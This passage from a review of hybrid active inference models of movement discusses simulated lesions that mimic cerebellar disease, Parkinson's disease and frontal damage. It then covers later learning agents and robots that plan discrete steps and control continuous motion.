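If the cerebellum estimates smoothness over time, damage to it should also impair the perception of motion. Parr and colleagues cite an experiment in which cerebellar patients needed a stronger signal than healthy people to judge the movement of dots. However, *Time and Mind*, a review of timing in cerebral palsy, reports that people with cerebellar damage become more variable in timing discrete movements, while their continuous movements are relatively spared. The review takes this to mean that the cerebellum times events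 and does not regulate continuous movement. This interpretation conflicts with the arm model, in which λ belongs to the continuous level.

### Low confidence and Parkinson's disease

The next lesion lowered γ, the confidence in policies, without changing the continuous level. Friston and Parr (2026) still link γ with dopamine in *The phantastic organ*. *Dopamine, Affordance and Active Inference* (2012) had already simulated dopamine depletion as a very simple model of Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine-producing cells die.

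A small calculation shows why low confidence shortens a movement. Suppose the hand is at one corner of an equilateral triangle and should move clockwise. Let G be 0 for moving clockwise and 1 for moving anticlockwise or staying still, and suppose nothing else affects the choice between policies. As in the eye model, the attracting point is the weighted average of the proposed locations.

| | Clockwise | Anticlockwise | Stay | Distance of attracting point from the corner |
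|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 4 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.97 of a step |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 of a step |

At high confidence, the attracting point lies almost exactly where the clockwise policy would put it. At low confidence, it is nearer the corner and about 26 degrees off course, toward the middle of the triangle.

The simulated arm behaved much like this. It began with very small movements, made slightly larger ones, moved to the centre of the triangle and then drifted back to its starting point. The hand followed the attracting points reliably, but the points were in the wrong places. Parr and colleagues compare this with the late, slow and small movements of people with Parkinson's disease. They liken the initial series of small movements to festination, the hurried, shuffling steps of some patients, although festination usually affects the legs.

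The model also suggests an explanation for kinesia paradoxa, in which a person who can barely move suddenly moves fluently in a particular setting. For example, some patients who freeze when they walk can ride a bicycle. Parr and colleagues propose that the direct pathway through the basal ganglia carries the influence of G, which needs dopamine, and that the indirect pathway carries the influence of E, which can persist without dopamine. In the example above, if being on a moving bicycle raises the prior for the clockwise policy to 0.9 and leaves 0.05 for each of the others, the probability of the clockwise policy is 0.92 even when γ is only 0.25.

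They explain effort similarly, equating how effortful a movement is with how implausible it is under the prior, so a loss of γ makes it harder for goals to overcome that prior. Herz and Brown, in *Moving, fast and slow*, also consider effort important to the slowness of Parkinson's disease, but they approach it through optimal control.

The lesion did not produce the best-known sign of the disease, a tremor at rest. Parr and colleagues reply that monkeys with damage to the same dopamine-producing region do not develop a resting tremor either, unless they have further damage elsewhere. The tremor may therefore come from disturbances in other parts of the network. This defence is reasonable, but it means γ models only part of the disease. The simulated deficit is also severe. The hand never reached a new target, whereas many people with Parkinson's disease can reach a target, though slowly.

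### When the context changes

For the last lesion, Parr and colleagues weakened the array A that links the two discrete levels, so the slow level no longer gave the fast level clear information about where the hand was starting and which way it should move. After each change of target, the attracting point often moved toward the centre before the fast level inferred the right direction from its own observations, but every reach still ended in the correct place.

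They compare this with the executive problems that follow frontal lobe damage, especially perseveration, which means continuing a behaviour after the situation has changed. This comparison is looser than the earlier ones, because a patient who perseverates may keep sorting cards by an old rule despite repeated correction, whereas the simulated arm hesitated briefly and then moved correctly.

Each discrete lesion reduces confidence in any plan of action. Parr and colleagues therefore predict that brain scans should show weaker basal ganglia signals when people with frontal damage or people with Parkinson's disease switch between tasks.

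### Inferring when to move

The arm model takes the length of each step as given, so it explains little about rhythm. Yet clinicians often check for Parkinson's disease by asking a patient to tap a finger repeatedly. In *Inferring when to move*, Parr, Oswal and Manohar (2025) simulated a person making an alternating movement in time with a regular sound. Their generative model contains internal clocks with different speeds. It infers which clock best explains the sound and links each movement to a part of that clock's cycle. For instance, if beats arrive every 500 milliseconds, a 400-millisecond clock would be 100 milliseconds early for the first beat and 200 for the second, so a 500-millisecond clock would quickly become more probable.

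By disrupting the model's priors, they reproduced three features of Parkinson's disease: movements that become progressively smaller, festination, and the breakdown of repetitive movement. They also reproduced some of the disease's electrical signs in the brain. The clocks may help explain why a metronome or stripes painted on the floor can make patients' movements more fluent, since a regular cue gives better evidence about which rhythm to follow.

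In *Does the Clock Tick Slower or Faster in Parkinson's Disease?*, Tokushige, Terao and colleagues (2018) describe a puzzle that a choice among clocks might also explain. Some studies suggest that patients' internal clocks run slow, yet festination suggests that they run fast. A brain that settles on the wrong clock could in principle choose one that is too slow or too fast.

Other researchers think that the brain uses one adjustable timer. According to *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025), many neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum gradually change their firing before a timed action, at a rate that varies with the delay. *Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control* (2026) describes models based on this gradual ramping as particularly successful for self-timed actions. Parr, Oswal and Manohar simulated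 movements paced by an external sound, so the two kinds of model may describe different abilities.

### How much a match can prove

The complete class theorems imply that some set of priors will reproduce a swinging reflex or a shrinking step, whether or not the brain uses those priors. Parr and colleagues use this to characterize a disorder by finding priors under which the patient's behaviour would be optimal, then narrowing the choice using anatomy and other clinical signs. A proposed cerebellar lesion would be a poor hypothesis, they write, if it produced pendular reflexes without clumsy reaching. The changes to Π and λ passed tests of both reflexes and reaching, which makes them more convincing than the changes to γ and A, for which only the reaching task was relevant. But neurologists already knew all of these signs, so the simulations did not predict anything new about them.

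Active inference still allows different explanations of Parkinson's disease. *Minds and Brains, Sleep and Psychiatry* (2020) suggests that patients cannot move because they fail to turn down proprioceptive precision, so evidence of being still immediately overrides the intention to move. *Evidence and implications of abnormal predictive coding in dementia* (2021) gives a similar explanation. The arm model instead represents the parkinsonian lesion as a loss of confidence in policies. It uses excessive sensory precision to represent corticospinal damage, and this leaves reaching intact. Samara argues that such flexibility weakens the conclusions researchers can draw, and proposes that they state in advance what the brain is predicting, over what timescale, and how they will measure prediction error.

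*Prediction in action*, a review that compares active inference with its main rivals, finds existing work broadly consistent with some of the theory's predictions but calls the overall support "fragmentary". Most of the studies it covers were not designed to distinguish active inference from competing theories. The review identifies some predictions that could distinguish them, including an early and unspecific reduction in sensory precision that must occur before a movement can start. People with corticospinal damage are an interesting group in which to test this prediction, because the arm model implies that they lack some of that reduction and can still reach.

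*Exploration of sensory-motor tradeoff behavior in Parkinson's disease* (2022), a study in optimal control, compares a model with patients more strictly. People with and without the disease caught a virtual falling ball that vanished as soon as they began to move. The researchers estimated each person's sensory and motor uncertainty and calculated the best moment to stop watching and start moving. Both groups mostly moved earlier than the calculation predicted. No one has yet run a comparable test of the arm model, in which data from individual patients could prove it wrong, although Parr and colleagues hope eventually to estimate its parameters for each patient and use them to simulate alternative treatments.

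## Later agents that learn, track moving objects and change their minds

Like the person facing three lights, a robot has to choose among a few courses of action. It then has to drive motors whose positions vary continuously. The hybrid design gives the robot a planner that compares only a handful of options and a controller that can react quickly because it only has to correct errors. The design also lets the robot put a value on gaining information. In *Learning in Hybrid Active Inference Models*, Collis, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that when states are discrete, a program can calculate expected information gain exactly, whereas in continuous spaces it generally has to approximate.

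In 2021, Parr and colleagues suggested that artificial motor systems that work like human ones may also fail like them, so centuries of neurological research could help engineers understand faulty machines. For example, a robot that reaches for the empty space between two cups might have the same fault as their simulated arm when it had low confidence in its policies. The comparison depends on how closely the machine resembles the model, and most later agents drop at least one of the model's assumptions.

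### Learning the discrete states

In the eye and arm models, the modellers chose the discrete states and their locations in space in advance. Someone building a robot for an unfamiliar task may not know how to do this. They could divide the space into a grid, but each added joint angle multiplies the number of cells, and ten divisions for each of six angles make a million. Collis and colleagues wanted an agent to find a small number of useful regions by itself.

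They also object to the direction of influence in the original design, where the discrete states follow their own transition table and drive the continuous states. If the body fails to carry out a decision, the table can represent this only as a chance failure. For example, a car in a valley may have an engine too weak to climb the hill from a standstill. Whether accelerating takes it over the top depends on its current speed, which a table of moves from "valley" to "hilltop" doesn't include.

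Their agent learns a recurrent switching linear dynamical system, which divides a space into regions and describes the motion within each region by a simple linear rule:

x_(t+1) = A_z x_t + B_z u_t + b_z + noise

Here x is the continuous state (the car's position and velocity), u is the control input (the push from the engine) and z is the current region. A, B and b differ between regions, so a few linear rules can approximate a curved landscape. The system is "recurrent" because the next region depends on the continuous state:

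P(z_(t+1)) = softmax(W_x x_t + W_u u_t + r)

The weights, W and r, determine where the boundaries lie. The agent estimates all of these numbers from its own experience and revises them every 1,000 steps.

The planner uses the regions as its discrete states. It works out which regions share a border, allows moves only between neighbours, and estimates how much control each move would require. It then scores sequences of moves by expected free energy, which includes a bonus for trying moves whose results the planner has rarely observed.

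To turn "go to region j" into a movement, the agent searches for a point that clearly belongs to region j and makes it the controller's target. Suppose two regions meet at position 0 and the probability of being in the right-hand one is 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). This probability keeps rising with x, so a search for its maximum would never end. Collis and colleagues stop the search when the probability passes 0.7, which happens here at about x = 0.21.

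The agent replans when it enters a new region or has stayed in one for too long, rather than on a fixed cycle like the eye model's 250 milliseconds. Between plans, a feedback controller keeps correcting its course.

Collis and colleagues tested the agent on Continuous Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to reach a flag. The only reward is at the flag, so an agent that never reaches it has little to learn from. The agent divided the problem into five regions. Over six runs of 20 episodes, it found the flag and then returned to it consistently. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, Actor-Critic and Soft Actor-Critic, had not found it by the end.

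This was a hard test for the two rivals, which had at most 4,000 steps (no more than 200 per episode) to learn by trial and error, without a model of the car or a strong incentive to explore. In a separate comparison, the agent explored about as much of the space as an algorithm designed for exploration, although that algorithm had an easier version of the task. The result is good evidence that learned regions make exploration efficient, but only in a problem with two state variables.

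Collis and colleagues expect their linear approximations to perform somewhat worse in the long run than more flexible methods. To keep planning manageable, they also have to assume that where the car enters a region matters much less than which region it enters. This assumption brings back some of the separation between levels that they criticized.

They describe the original model as executing each decision "in a ballistic manner", meaning that the movement can't be steered once it starts. This is only partly fair, because reflexes in the arm model correct deviations throughout the movement, and the Parr and Friston eye model keeps revising its estimates as the eye turns. But the prior over the attracting point stays the same until the discrete level next updates, so if the target moves in the meantime, the hand or eye continues toward the old location.

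### Reaching for things that move

That delay hardly matters for a light on a wall, but it could make a robot miss a ball. In their 2025 model, Priorelli and Stoianov replace the fixed locations with candidate trajectories. Each option m has a function, f_m, that gives the velocity the hand would have if it were pursuing that option from its present position, x. The downward message averages these velocities, weighting each by the probability of its option, v_m:

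η′ = Σ v_m f_m(x)

Suppose the hand is at 0, a tool is 10 units to the right and a ball is 4 units to the left. The agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to reaching for the tool and 0.1 to reaching for the ball. If each function sets a velocity toward its object equal to the distance to it, the probability-weighted average velocity is 9 − 0.4 = 8.6 to the right. When the tool drifts to 12, the average rises to 10.4 without any new decision.

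Bayesian model reduction still produces the upward message, but it now compares the hand's actual velocity with the velocity each option predicts, so the agent can infer which object the hand is moving toward long before it arrives. The agent can also apply the same calculation to someone else's arm to infer what that person is reaching for.

Priorelli and Stoianov tested the model on a simulated arm with four joints, which had to pick up a moving tool and touch a moving ball with its tip. The agent represents three postures: the arm's current one, one that would reach the tool, and one that would reach the ball if the tool were an extra segment of the arm. It keeps updating the posture for the ball while reaching for the tool. Its planner has six states, which combine the hand's location (at the tool, at the ball or at neither) with whether it has grasped the tool, and it replans every 10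 time steps.

They ran 150 trials with a moving tool, 150 with a moving ball and 150 with both moving. Each trial lasted 3,000 steps. The objects moved at up to 8 pixels per step in a square 1,300 pixels wide, so the fastest could cross it in about 160 steps. A trial succeeded if the agent picked up the tool and kept the tool's tip within 100 pixels of the ball, on average, over the last 300 steps.

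The agent could complete all three versions of the task when the objects were still or slow. It also coped well with a fast tool, but it succeeded less often as the ball moved faster, and its success rate dropped slightly further when both objects moved. Slow tools caused some failures because they often drifted out of reach.

The standard for success is looser than "touching the ball" suggests, since 100 pixels is about 8% of the width of the square. The simulation also made the task easier by attaching the tool to the hand on contact and giving the agent the objects' positions directly. Priorelli and Stoianov still wrote the generative model by hand, so Collis and colleagues' main objection applies to this agent too.

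Such tasks may not need a planner. In an earlier paper, *Slow but flexible or fast but rigid?*, Priorelli and Stoianov (2024) compared two simulated agents that had to pick up a moving object and place it somewhere else. The hybrid agent planned its sequence of movements. The other agent had only a continuous level, with the order of the movements and the switches between them built in. The continuous-only agent performed better and used much less computation, but was less flexible.

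A builder who knows the right sequence in advance may therefore do better without the discrete level, because the hybrid agent has to accumulate evidence before each decision while a fast object keeps moving. However, tuning may explain some of the gap between the two agents. According to the project's web page, *Discrete or continuous?*, they also had different precisions and different strengths of attraction to their targets.

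Priorelli and Stoianov think that practice might turn an agent that plans each step into one whose continuous dynamics include the switches between steps, as when an athlete's movements become automatic. This might explain where motor chunks come from, which the 2021 arm model did not. So far it is a proposal about learning, based on a comparison of two agents that they built separately.

### When the movement changes the decision

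People often begin to move before they have decided where to go. In experiments that track the hand, they may start out between two targets, curve toward one, and sometimes switch to the other partway. In *Embodied decisions as active inference*, Priorelli, Stoianov and Pezzulo (2025) built a hybrid agent that decides and moves at the same time and treats its own movement as evidence about which choice is correct.

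The agent controls an arm with three joints and has to reach whichever of two circles will receive more of 15 cues. The cues appear one at a time, and the agent may move whenever it likes. At each step it updates its belief, s, about which circle is correct:

s_new = softmax(ln s_old + ln(A_cᵀ o_c) + k ln(A_hᵀ o_h))

The second term is the evidence from the latest cue, o_c. The third is the evidence from the hand's motion, o_h, which the agent gets by comparing the hand's actual velocity with the velocity that would take it to each circle. The number k determines how much the motion counts.

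In most of the simulations, the agent assumed that a cue appears in the correct circle 60% of the time. A cue on the left therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the left circle by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the hand is heading left and the comparison of velocities gives probabilities of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, then with k = 0.2 the motion multiplies the odds by 9^0.2, or about 1.55. A hand that is clearly moving left counts for slightly more than one additional cue on the left, and it counts again at every step, so a single cue on the right is no longer enough to shift the agent's belief.

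Priorelli and colleagues first set k to zero and ran 100 trials in each of three conditions. The probability that a cue favoured the correct circle started at 80% in congruent trials, 50% in neutral trials and 20% in incongruent trials, and rose to 100% after eight cues. The hand strayed from a straight path by an average of 57 units in congruent trials, 88 in neutral trials and 126 in incongruent trials, where it usually set off toward the wrong circle and turned back. This agrees with the finding that people's paths curve more when they are less certain.

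With the motion included, the agent changed its mind less often when the circles were farther apart. It did so in 29 of 100 neutral trials when they were close, 20 when they were at a medium distance and 8 when they were far apart. The drop from 29 to 20 could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 29 to 8 is very unlikely to be. People behave the same way, and the usual explanation is that they consider the effort of changing direction. The model reproduces the pattern without calculating effort. When the circles are far apart, the hand's motion fits one of them much better than the other, so it is stronger evidence for the original choice.

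The agent also has an urgency setting, which controls how confident it must be before it moves. At high urgency it sets off at once and corrects itself later. At low urgency it waits, like the agents in traditional models, which decide before they act, and it sometimes misses the deadline.

Priorelli and colleagues compared the speed and accuracy of four models in neutral trials. The model with the best results moved instantly to its chosen circle, which no body could do. When they added a realistic movement time of 125 steps to that model, it did worse than both agents that moved while deciding. Of those two, the agent that used its own motion as evidence did better.

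Unsurprisingly, an agent saves time by moving while it thinks. The benefit of using its own motion as evidence is less obvious. The hand moves left only because earlier cues pointed left, so treating its motion as further evidence counts those cues twice. Moving the hand also doesn't change where the next cue will appear, whereas movement in the eye model at least changed where the eye was looking.

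In an incongruent trial, where the early cues misled, the agent that used its own motion as evidence committed to the wrong circle and ignored the later cues. The same agent without this evidence changed its mind. Priorelli and colleagues acknowledge that the value of commitment depends on the task. Commitment helps an agent ignore a stray cue, but a robot working where early cues are often wrong would need a low value of k or a way to adjust it.

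They also let the agent learn across trials which circle was usually correct. After several incongruent trials with the same answer, it began to set off toward the correct circle despite the early cues. When the answer changed after ten trials, the agent hesitated and its path curved more until it learned the new pattern.

### From simulated arms to robots

*Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) applies the hybrid design to robots that fetch objects from drawers and refrigerators, carry them between rooms and put them down. A discrete active inference planner plans the steps of each task, and a continuous active inference controller moves the whole body. The tasks are much longer and more complicated than touching a ball with a stick. The system outperformed the leading alternatives on all three tasks of a robotics benchmark.

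In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) used a physical robot with six degrees of freedom, including its gripper. The robot had a dish, a pot with a lid, and a pan in front of it, along with a red ball, a blue ball or both. When the lid was on, the robot could not see whether the pot contained a ball. They chose eight patterns of movement, such as moving an object from one container to another, and operated the robot remotely to record five demonstrations of each workable pair of patterns.

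Neural networks learned from these recordings to predict what the camera would see and to compress each sequence of motor actions into a short code. The code has two parts, each from a limited set. If each set had eight entries, for example, there would be 64 possible codes. The robot predicts where each code would lead and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. Another network expands that code into a sequence of movements for the robot to carry out. Fujii and Murata report high success rates across the manipulation tasks, and the robot switched between pursuing its goal and exploring when it was uncertain.

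The robot keeps the idea of scoring a short list of options by expected free energy, but it replaces most of the other machinery.

| | Parr and Friston | Fujii and Murata |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the options | The modeller | Human demonstrations |
| Use of the scores | Average over all policies | Choose the single best code |
| Production of movement | Reflexes fulfil predicted sensations | A network outputs a sequence of actions |
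| Return of evidence | Bayesian model reduction | A network infers hidden states from observations |

Choosing one code keeps the robot from reaching for the space between two targets. However, its active inference model commits to a whole sequence of actions at a time, so "ballistic" describes this robot better than it describes the original arm. The robot's success supports discrete planning with expected free energy, but it is not evidence for attracting points or reflexes.

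Other work on robot learning has found advantages in combining discrete and continuous actions. Fujii and Murata attribute some recent progress in learning from demonstrations to systems that generate several steps of movement at once. Collis and colleagues cite work on imitation in which dividing an expert's movement into pieces, each with its own stabilizing controller, kept small errors from building up.

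An older experiment, from *Continuous-Discrete Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Control in Robotics* (2020), isolates the effect of a discrete choice more clearly. A real Sawyer robot arm had to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. The learning algorithm failed to learn the task when it controlled both the arm and the gripper through continuous velocities, but solved it completely when the gripper could only open or close at full speed and the arm remained continuous. The restriction helped because the robot explored more effectively when the gripper always moved at full speed. Similarly, Collis and colleagues' agent explored more of the mountain car's space than random continuous actions did, even without its bonus for information. The Sawyer robot learned from ordinary rewards, so this advantage doesn't require active inference.
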